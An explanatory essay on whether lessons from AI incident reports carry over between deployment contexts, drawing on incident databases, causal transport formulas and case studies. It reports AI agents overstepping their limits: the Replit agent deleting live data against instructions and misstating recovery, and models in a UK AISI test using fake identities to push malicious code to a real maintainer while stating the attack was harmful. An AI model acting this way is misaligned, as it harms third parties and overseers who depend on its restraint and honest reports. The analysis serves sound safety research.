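# How Well Lessons from AI Incident Reports Transfer Across Deployment Contexts

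## What AI incident reports are and what it means for a lesson to transfer

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm. For example, a social network's translation feature turns "good morning" into "attack them" and the user who posted it is arrested, or a medical transcription tool adds an invented drug habit to a patient's record. An incident report is any written account of such an event. Many are news stories, but court filings, recall notices and regulators' findings also count. A postmortem is a report in which the organisation involved, or its investigators, explain what happened, why, and what they changed afterwards. An incident database collects reports so that people can search and classify them.

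The purpose of collecting incident reports is to prevent repeated failures. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, which introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), Sean McGregor (2020) argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because intelligent systems were causing harm "without a collective memory of their failings". The database would let a team find out, before launch, what can go wrong with a system like theirs. McGregor took the idea from commercial aviation, which keeps a shared archive of accidents and close calls, but noted that aviation accidents happen in a well-defined operational context, while intelligent systems can be used in any context.

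A lesson from an AI incident is a claim that a particular chain of causes, or mechanism, led to a harm and that a particular change would prevent it. The lesson transfers when it reduces harm in a setting other than the one it came from, which may be very different. Reading about somebody else's failure or writing a policy that mentions it doesn't by itself count as transfer.

### Whether harm that never happened counts

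A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation has separate words for near misses and harmful events. In McGregor's example, a small cockpit fire is an "incident" if the crew put it out quickly and an "accident" if it burns one of them. People who collect AI failures use "incident" for harmful events, and they disagree about whether near misses belong in the same category.

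*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not.

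The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that develops common policy standards, counts an event as an "AI incident" only if it results in actual harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits the term to events that lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are "AI hazards". AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC), an independent repository, uses a broader definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes that definition, which includes a public event that "causes or potentially causes harm".

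The robot whose power the worker cut is therefore an incident for AIID, a hazard for the OECD and, once the event becomes public, probably an incident for AIAAIC. These differences make totals hard to compare and affect what a reader can learn. An engineer who wants to know whether automatic shutdown works would learn most from the robot that stopped itself. AIID's rule is reasonable for an archive of harm, but it tends to exclude that robot and other cases in which safeguards worked. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

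The sources often don't show whether an incident caused harm or was a near miss. Under an early labelling scheme at the AI Incident Database, annotators marked 41 incidents as harm caused and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for another 44.

### The main public collections

McGregor began work on AIID in late 2018, at first with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. The Responsible AI Collaborative, founded to look after the database, now runs it, as McGregor recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can submit a public document, and editors decide whether it describes a new event or one already on file. In 2020 the entry for the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes held 18 reports. On 21 September 2026 the front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident 1697 and report 7977 as the newest.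 Those are serial numbers, so the true totals may be a little lower. AIID records allegations and does not rule on them. Its editors summarise each incident in about 500 characters and leave out their own analysis, so any real account of causes has to come from the attached reports.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on automation. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with Event Registry, a service that groups world news into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and write the summaries and labels. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of about 24 a day. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incident numbers from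 May through July, so AIM grows by roughly as much in a week as the database did in those three months.

Part of the difference is scope. AIM's entries for 1 December 2026 include a warning from the Danish central bank about AI and cyber risk, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. AIM labels both as hazards, but neither describes a failure whose mechanism could be identified. AIM also attaches articles to an event for only four days, which matters more for learning because later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Investigators usually need far longer than four days to work out a cause, so their findings will tend to be separate from the original entry, if they appear at all.

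AIAAIC started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as open and independent of both government and industry. Members of the public can submit cases through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check each submission against a user guide. The repository covers controversies as well as harms, such as a backlash against a system whose workings nobody would explain. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) calls it the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents. Its current size is unclear, but an old self-description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* gives a minimum of "1,000+" entries.

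The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by risk, cause and severity of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the number of incidents as 1,600. Because the tracker adds no incidents of its own, a failure that appears in both sources counts only once.

### Deployment context

Deployment context is everything around a model that shapes what it does: the intended use, the tools and permissions it has, the people who use it, the oversight, the organisation that runs it, and the law that applies. Atherton and McGregor count much of this as part of an AI system, which can include interfaces, databases, human operators and office workflows as well as the model. One of their examples is a chatbot with authority to change account credentials. Without that authority, the same model could not hand an account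 to an attacker.

One model is often used in several products. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini is both a chatbot and part of Google Search. In another case, an Australian patient agreed to let an AI "scribe" take notes at a first appointment with a urologist, and the scribe reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to the record (AI Incident Database, incident 1695). Suppose the language model behind the scribe also writes the minutes in an app for office meetings.

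The model could make the same error at the same rate in the clinic and the office and do serious harm only in the clinic. Other doctors will rely on the medical record it produces there, whereas most people skim a meeting summary. The scribe may also have permission to write into the patient's file, while the minutes app emails a draft. The doctor who is supposed to check the note has another patient waiting, and the patient it describes may not see it for months. Everyone who gets the minutes was at the meeting, so someone would probably correct an invented remark about drugs within the hour. The clinic also answers to health regulators and must follow medical privacy law, while the office answers mostly to its own managers.

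### Four steps, any of which can fail

For a lesson to get from the clinic to the office, or from anywhere to anywhere else, four things have to happen:

1. A report exists, and someone who could use it finds it.
2. That reader sees that it is relevant to their own system.
3. Its causal claim holds in the new setting.
4. Someone there makes a change, and the change reduces harm.

A lesson transfers only if every step succeeds. If each of the four steps had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of success, given success at the earlier ones, only about 41 per cent of lessons would transfer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This is why a bigger database may achieve little if readers can't use what is in it.

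Many incidents never produce a public report. Others are reported publicly but take years to appear where outsiders would look for them. In October 2022, a local television station reported the arrest of a Kansas police lieutenant for using Flock Safety licence-plate readers to monitor his estranged wife. The AI Incident Database (AIID) did not add the case, as incident 1690, until the late summer of 2026. For nearly four years, a police chief searching the database for that product would not have found the case.

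The second step depends on the reader's imagination as much as on the search engine. McGregor describes a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer types "translate" into AIID, gets 40 reports, and finds the "good morning" arrest among them. The search works because the keyword is obvious. The developers of the minutes app have no particular reason to type "scribe", let alone "urologist", and if they found incident 1695, they might well assume it was relevant only to medicine.

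Even if the developers read the incident record properly, they still need to know why the scribe invented the mushrooms. If background noise made it mishear a word, a better microphone might help. If the model fills gaps with plausible text, a better microphone won't help, and the developers need a way to check each statement against the recording. It's often impossible to tell from an incident record which explanation is right. AIID considers a system implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. Meeting that test makes the AI one of the causes, but doesn't identify what to fix. Even in the heavily documented case of the 737 MAX 8, McGregor noted that people disagreed about how far technology or human factors were to blame.

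In the fourth step, someone must make a change and the change must prevent harm, though the second requirement is easy to forget. In McGregor's translation example, the risk officer learns that no technique could then rule out such errors, and that good practice is to mark the text clearly as a machine translation. Adding the label is a change, but whether it prevents an arrest depends on the police officer who reads the post. International reporting standards don't cover this second requirement. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) aims for organisations to learn from harms elsewhere in the world and prevent repeats, but it offers no specific guidelines on what to do after an incident.

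It is also hard to check afterwards whether a change worked. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count of incidents combines: how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. If use of a product triples while harm per use falls by half, the number of harmful events still rises by 50 per cent, so a lesson that made each use safer would appear in the database to have failed.

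### Four distances

The third and fourth steps are harder the more the new setting differs from the original. The difference is smallest when the same product is used at another site. AIID's incident 1697 concerns a police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used Flock's system to track a romantic partner and that person's other partners. The product and the type of misuse match the Kansas case and only the police department differs, so a remedy such as regular audits of officers' searches could be applied in both places almost unchanged. Atherton and McGregor call a close repeat a "variant", meaning a distinct incident with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. They allow editors to link less similar incidents as related, but warn that the link does not prove a common cause.

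The next case is the same model used in another product, as with the scribe and the minutes app. The model has the same tendencies in both products, but the second product lacks the checks that the first product's designers built around it.

A lesson may also have to transfer to another model with the same use, such as a rival company's scribe. In McGregor's example, a product manager planning a recommender system for children reads that YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and writes requirements for content moderation and marketing as well as for the technology. The users and stakes are much the same in these cases, but the technical cause may be quite different.

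Whether a change of model or a change of product matters more depends on what caused the incident. If the scribe's error came from its model, a minutes app that uses the same model is close to the clinic's case, and a rival's scribe that uses a different model may be far from it. The rival's scribe is the closer case if the trouble was a hurried doctor who signed the note without reading it.

The largest change of context is usually a move to another sector. In McGregor's example, a camera system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. An engineer working on a self-driving car could conclude that pictures of people cause image recognition errors, and add such pictures to the car's safety tests. The model, product, users and purpose are all different, and only a fairly abstract fact about cameras and photographs transfers. The lesson is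 plausible, but McGregor presents it as a possible use of the database, not as something an engineer had done.

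## Arguments for and against lessons carrying over

The main argument for transfer is McGregor's claim that AI companies repeat one another's mistakes because they have no shared record of them. If the same failures recur at different companies, their causes can't be entirely specific to one product, and a company that had known about an earlier failure might have avoided its own. As an encouraging precedent, McGregor cites an estimate that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and gives the industry's shared archive some of the credit. People who already want a safeguard can also use a public record to show sceptical colleagues a case in which someone was hurt without it.

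Many AI products now run on the same few models, so a failure in one product can recur in others. A model that invents text in a medical scribe will probably also do so in an app that writes meeting minutes. Models from different companies may share errors too, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

Organisations can resemble each other even where their technology differs. Toft and Reynolds (2005), in *General organisational learning*, drew on interviews about how organisations learn from disasters. They use "organisational isomorphism" to mean similarities that let one organisation learn from another's disaster. A hospital and a bank, for example, do different work, but both may ask a busy employee to approve the output of a system that is nearly always right, and in both places the employee may stop reading that output. Toft and Reynolds call the goal of such learning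 "active foresight", which means anticipating what could cause a disaster and acting to reduce the risk.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence for a shared memory's value than they seem, because the people involved often already knew the lesson. Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, noted that people often know the cause of a disaster beforehand and do little or nothing about it. Coles (2014), in *Learning the Lessons from Major Incidents*, describes how communication failed between emergency workers underground and on the surface during the 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London. A public inquiry recommended technical changes, but the authorities hadn't made all of them when bombers attacked the London Underground in July 2005, and much the same problems returned.

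Aviation has had similar delays. Choularton (2001), in *Complex learning*, describes a fault in the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner that could make the slats, movable panels on the front of the wing, retract during take-off. It contributed to a crash in Chicago in 1979 that killed 273 people. A similar accident had happened in Pakistan two years earlier, and the problem recurred in 1981 and 1982. The manufacturer had known about the fault before any of these accidents but put the odds at one in a billion. The device that prevented it cost a few thousand dollars and took a few hours to install.

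In both cases nobody made the change in time, even though the lesson applied almost perfectly to the next event, which involved the same railway or aircraft. A database helps people find a report and see that it is relevant, but people had already done both. A database by itself doesn't provide a regulator, an independent investigator, a strong pilots' union or passengers who won't fly if flying isn't safe. Choularton, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, attributes aviation's long improvement partly to these.

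### Why a lesson might not carry over

In *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (August 2026), Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argue for caution by comparing AI failures with security flaws in ordinary software. A software flaw exists "at rest", they say, because it sits in the code whether or not anybody exploits it. A catalogue such as CVE, a public list of known software vulnerabilities, can therefore warn every user of that code at once. Outside security, most AI harms have no such flaw behind them. A hiring model trained on biased records reproduces their patterns, as it was trained to do. A text generator that invents a citation is still meeting its design objective of producing plausible text. The harm arises only when people use the system for something it doesn't do reliably.

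Kornilova and colleagues make a point that weakens the argument that lessons carry over between systems sharing a model. A widely used model will be involved in incidents across many unrelated applications, and most of those incidents will be irrelevant to any one company. An incident involving a completely different model may be highly relevant. They recommend matching incidents by intended use, so they object to using the model's name as a guide to relevance, not to the idea that lessons can transfer.

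The contrast with software flaws is also less sharp for AI agents, which act through software tools. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) argue that "agent failures are system failures", in which the model's behaviour combines with its credentials, its access to tools, untrusted content and the authority people have delegated to it. An auditor can inspect several of these factors in advance. If an agent has permission to delete customers' live data, that weakness exists even when the agent isn't running, whichever model the company installs.

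Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, raised a related doubt, that AI failures had so far tended to be specific to a system and its context. They contrasted this with older reporting systems, such as aviation's, where many problems come from a faulty component that different systems share, so one repair can serve them all. AI has since become more like aviation in this respect, as more products have come to use the same general-purpose models. Their other point, which has held up better, is that AI incident databases mostly record what an observer can see, such as the sector and location, and contain much less about underlying causes. How similar two incidents look doesn't establish whether they have the same cause.

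Perrow, who studied accidents as failures of whole systems, argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are inevitable in some complex systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways and trouble spreads before people can stop it. Several failures, each trivial on its own, then combine into a disaster. If that combination never occurs again, a fix for it protects against very little. The fix may even do harm, since Choularton reports Perrow's point that backup systems add complexity and, with it, new ways to fail.

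*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) also starts from systems theory and treats safety as dependent on context. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control over how the parts of a system, including people and management, behave together. A component that is safe in one system may therefore be dangerous in another. This view leaves more room for learning than Perrow's, because investigators can ask which control was missing and whether other systems lack it too.

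These doubts matter less for incidents that had few causes. An accident that required only an agent with the wrong permission can happen wherever an agent has that permission, while one that required six coincidences may never happen again.

### Context, mechanism and outcome

A safeguard can work in one place and fail in another, and it is often possible to find out why. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed a method for doing so in evaluations of social programmes such as crime prevention. Pawson and Tilley (2004), in *Realist Evaluation*, think that "does it work?" is the wrong question, because nearly every programme works for some people in some circumstances. They look for three things instead: the mechanism by which a measure changes what people do, the context that allows the mechanism to operate, and the outcome that results. (Pawson and Tilley use "mechanism" for how a remedy works,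 not for how a harm came about, and a usable lesson needs both.)

One of their examples is a car park where thefts fall after the owner installs cameras. The cameras may help the police catch thieves. They may also scare thieves away, or attract more drivers, whose comings and goings make theft riskier. An evaluator can count the arrests that came from the footage and work out how much of the fall they explain. The answer matters to the owner of the next car park, because cameras have to be easy to see if they work by scaring thieves, whereas catching thieves requires somebody to watch the screens and police close enough to respond.

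A hospital may therefore share the relevant context with a bank but not with another hospital on the same street. The measure itself can also change the context. Pawson and Tilley describe town-centre cameras that worried young troublemakers at first. Once the troublemakers had learned how the cameras worked, some staged mock fights in front of them to waste police time.

A UK government guide with the same title, *Realist evaluation*, recommends combining context, mechanism and outcome in a single sentence that researchers can test. For a confirmation prompt, which makes an AI agent ask for a person's approval before it deletes anything, the sentence might be, "When somebody is watching the agent, that person reads the prompt and refuses harmful deletions, so the data survive." Writing the claim out this way makes it clear that it gives no reason to expect any protection when nobody is watching.

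### A formula for transfer

Pawson and Tilley's scheme helps people work out what might change a safeguard's effect, but it doesn't produce a number. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out conditions under which researchers can calculate one. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect there may differ. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

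P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the treatment or safeguard, and y is the outcome of interest.
- do(x) means that somebody deliberately puts x in place. This differs from observing places that already have x, which may be more careful in other ways too.
- z is a feature of the context that changes how well x works, such as age in the medical trial.
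- P is a probability in the original setting, and P\* is a probability in the new one. The vertical bar means "given".
- Σ<sub>z</sub> means "work this out for every value of z and add up the results".

P(y | do(x), z) is how often the safeguard produced the outcome in the original setting for one value of z, and P\*(z) is how common that value is in the new setting. The left-hand side, P\*(y | do(x)), is how often the safeguard should produce the outcome in the new setting overall.

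In an invented example, two companies use the same coding agent with the same confirmation prompt. The prompt stops 90 per cent of harmful deletions when a person is watching and 20 per cent when nobody is. Staff watch 80 per cent of the agent's runs at the first company and 10 per cent at the second. The agent attempts harmful deletions equally often in watched and unwatched runs. Here x is the prompt, y is "the harmful deletion is stopped", and z is whether anybody is watching.

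| | Watched runs | Unwatched runs | Harmful deletions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 76% |
| Second company | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 27% |

Of every 100 harmful deletions the agent attempts, 24 get through at the first company and 73 at the second, even though both use the same model, product and safeguard.

If the first company's postmortem gives only the total of 76 per cent, the second company can't work out what to expect. A prompt that stopped 76 per cent of harmful deletions whether or not anybody was watching would produce the same total at the first company, and would also stop 76 per cent at the second. An incident report therefore has to record z and, ideally, how well the safeguard worked for each value of z. The second company also has to know how many of its own runs people watch.

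### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes that the prompt works equally well at both companies once z is the same. That would be false if the agent at the second company could also delete data with a command that doesn't trigger the prompt. The 90 per cent figure would then be wrong there, and no reweighting would correct it. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such assumptions in "selection diagrams", maps of causes and effects with markers wherever two settings might differ. If every part of the map needs a marker, the two settings have no known mechanism in common and the first provides no information about the second. Someone who understands both systems has to decide where the markers go, because the figures alone aren't enough to determine this.

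The formula can also fail when z is only a stand-in for the feature that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is language skill as a proxy for age. Suppose the first company using the coding agent recorded the time of day instead of whether anybody was watching. If its staff watch every daytime run and no night run, the prompt will appear to stop 90 per cent of harmful deletions by day and 20 per cent by night. A third company that does 80 per cent of its runs by day would then expect the prompt to stop 76 per cent. But if its staff start the agent each morning and then go into meetings, the runs are unwatched and the true figure is 20 per cent.

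Sometimes the safeguard changes z. Suppose staff at a fourth company watch 80 per cent of runs before the company adds the prompt, then feel safer and watch only 30 per cent. The company would expect the prompt to stop 76 per cent of harmful deletions but would get 41 per cent (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2). The right weights are the shares of watched and unwatched runs after the prompt is added, which Pearl and Bareinboim write as P\*(z | do(x)). The company can't know those shares in advance unless it runs a trial.

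Even where the formula holds, incident records usually can't supply the effect of a safeguard for each value of z. Kumar and colleagues' registry holds 487 records of events that involved AI agents, and they state that it can't show how well controls work. Among records in which a generative AI system took an action, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of those where the system needed a person's approval and 54 per cent of those where it was fully autonomous. This gap may reflect how events came to be in the registry rather than an effect of approval. The approval group contains only two records of attacks or accidental failures, compared with 33 in the autonomous group. The other records in the approval group are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm. Researchers can use incident records to identify human supervision as a z worth measuring, but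 they need an experiment to measure its effect.

### The Replit deletion at three levels of generality

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to one of its users, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agent did this during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that the agent had been told to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin had asked for something very like a confirmation prompt, but only as an instruction to the agent, which was still able to delete the data without approval.

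Accounts of the damage conflict. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent's output ruled out a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, but that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The AI-generated text in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". A reader who saw only the OECD's entry might conclude that Replit had no way to restore the data, and would miss the warning not to rely on an agent's output about whether recovery is possible. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will generate a plausible reason for almost anything when a user asks for one.

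Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases, used for building and testing, from production databases, which hold live data. It would also improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Masad as saying the separation was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically".

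It is possible to state the lesson of this incident narrowly or broadly:

1. Replit should keep the database that its coding agent works on separate from its users' live data.
2. Any organisation whose agent could do something hard to undo should block that action through permissions, and should not rely on written instructions.
3. Organisations should not give AI systems more power than they can control.

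The lesson about Replit's databases specifies exactly what an engineer should build. Unlike a confirmation prompt, a barrier between two databases works equally well whether or not anybody is watching, so the lesson should hold even at a company that supervises its agents badly. But it applies only to Replit and products much like it, and even there it has exceptions, such as an agent that needs access to live databases because its job is to repair them.

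The lesson about permissions applies much more widely, including to an agent that makes payments and to the medical scribe that writes into patients' files. But the reader has to work out more, such as which actions are hard to undo and what to do when the job requires one of them. A clinic might let the scribe save only a draft until the doctor signs it, and a bank might limit the size of each payment. The reader would need to know something about clinics or banks to get either solution from the Replit incident.

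The warning about power and control applies to every AI system, and hardly anyone would disagree with it. But a company could adopt it as policy without changing anything. The warning includes no mechanism, so an engineer has nothing to look for in the company's own system.

Pawson and Tilley favour explanations of "middle range", which lie between big policy ideas and the details of a single site. They argue that policymakers have only a few ways of influencing people, so the same mechanisms recur in programmes that look unrelated. For example, a scheme that gives poor smokers two weeks of free nicotine patches is also an incentive scheme, so its designers can use what researchers already know about incentives, which work better when the benefit is large and easy to obtain. The lesson about permissions is also middle-range. It identifies a mechanism that a company can check for in any product,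 an agent that can act against its instructions because nothing else stops it.

How deep a lesson goes is separate from how broadly it applies. Choularton observes that after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a warning buoy above the reef would have dealt only with the immediate cause. A deeper response would have tackled the repeated breaches of safety rules, such as the decision to stop using tugs to guide tankers out to sea, but that lesson is still specific, practical and about one stretch of water. In Replit's case, separating the databases removes the immediate cause. Investigators could learn more by finding out why the company released the agent without that separation, since the same reason might affect its other products.

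## Controlled experiments with models and with designers

An incident record describes a single event, so a reader can only guess whether it would have happened with a different model or clearer instructions. For AI agents, researchers can test this by replaying the incident in a simulated setting and changing one feature at a time to see how often the failure returns. Other researchers have run experiments on people to find out whether knowing about a past case changes how they handle a new one.

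### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Two organisations have separately replayed a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI had set AI agents a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most that the models could do, they left the internet connected and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous hacking.

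In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. This is a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target through software it uses. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The case is now *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database, although the OECD would probably class it as a hazard.

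Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3 per cent). That gap supports only tentative conclusions, because all the runs used the same challenge and some had faulty instructions that wrongly ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the 10 runs with such instructions. But faulty instructions can't fully explain the unsanctioned behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

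AISI also lists the open internet connection and the lack of live monitoring or any specific instruction not to deceive people. Another organisation that tests AI agents could draw a different lesson from each. No one can tell from the incident alone which change would have prevented the attack.

### Replaying the attack with clearer warnings

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays. A long-running agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so it periodically compresses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and edited it to read as if the agent had learned something different earlier.

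They began by replacing misleading words, such as "personas" for people who were real. Then they added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that its apparent link to the target network was a coincidence of names, and that the attack would affect real people. From each version of the summary they did two things:

- They let the agent carry on for up to 50 turns, while a language model with no internet access made up realistic replies to its commands.
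- They asked the agent directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise, for example whether the attack would harm a real person.

They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, which makes 225 for each model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added an explicit instruction to the summary not to attack these people, and the model still attacked them in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would usually put such a limit in the agent's instructions rather than in a summary, so a ban placed there may produce a different result.

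A company that read about this incident might reasonably decide to make sure its agents know when they are dealing with real people. In these replays, that remedy had no measurable effect on Mythos 5's attacks, while an explicit ban stopped most of them. If the company's engineers had tested the remedy by questioning the model, its answers would have reassured them even though it kept attacking.

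Other models failed in the same way as Mythos 5. The researchers ran the same continuations on 10 models, and in 42 per cent of all runs the agent continued the attack or at least prepared for one. In the main comparison of seven models, six, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they also answered that attacking would harm real people. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. The mismatch between answers and actions depended on the question, however. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three models, all of them Anthropic's.

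### Why Mythos 5 carried on

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that lets the model finish its task influences how it interprets the evidence. They catalogued 15 bad arguments that models produced for believing the maintainer was simulated. One of the most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence either way.

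Every bad argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Simple confusion should also have produced some bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Its answers also described the maintainer as simulated more often as an attack went on. The researchers had another model review what the agent had seen in 25 of these runs. According to its review, the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in one.

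This is fairly good evidence about how the model behaved, but much weaker evidence about why. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that allowed tasks to be completed, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its actions. The training hypothesis is the least supported part of the investigation, though it would be the most valuable lesson for other developers because it would show them what to fix before building their next model.

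### When the warning comes

Anthropic ran its own replays and published them on the same day as AISI's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started from early points in the record. That rate fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the reasoning the model had already written. In replays that started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of cases, and in only 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

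Much the same warning prevented most attacks when it came early and almost none when it came late. Anthropic hypothesises that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". This fits AISI's results, since AISI's replays also began in the middle of an attack, although the two organisations edited different parts of the record and their figures aren't strictly comparable. The transport formula requires contextual features like the timing of a warning, which an ordinary incident report would leave out. A company whose agents get their warnings at the start of a job could expect a large benefit, but one that relies on a supervisor to send a message once something looks wrong should expect very little and needs a way to stop the agent from outside.

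A warning's effect also depends on the model. In an earlier assessment of other incidents, from September 2026, Anthropic found that an older model, Opus 4.7, went ahead with an attack significantly less often when there were clues that it was unauthorised. In a different incident from the same group, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

UK AISI's remedies mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's judgement. AISI is adding finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to Anthropic, AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until its controls are stronger. An agent with no connection to the outside world can't send a maintainer anything, whether or not it believes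 the maintainer exists. But removing internet access makes the tests less realistic, since AISI provided it to give agents the resources that a human attacker would have.

### A hundred new scenarios

Both sets of replays have a weakness as comparisons between models. A different model that starts halfway through Mythos 5's record inherits a plan it might never have made. It may continue the attack because that seems the natural way to continue the text.

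AISI therefore built 100 new simulated security exercises, each with a specified target and an opening summary of failed attempts to solve the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model made no such attempt, they read its reasoning to see why.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
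|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
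| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Six of the eight models made the attempt at least once, including two from OpenAI, which had no part in building Anthropic's Mythos 5. The July incident was therefore relevant to OpenAI's customers too. This is the best experimental evidence so far that an incident involving one vendor's AI can be informative about another vendor's product.

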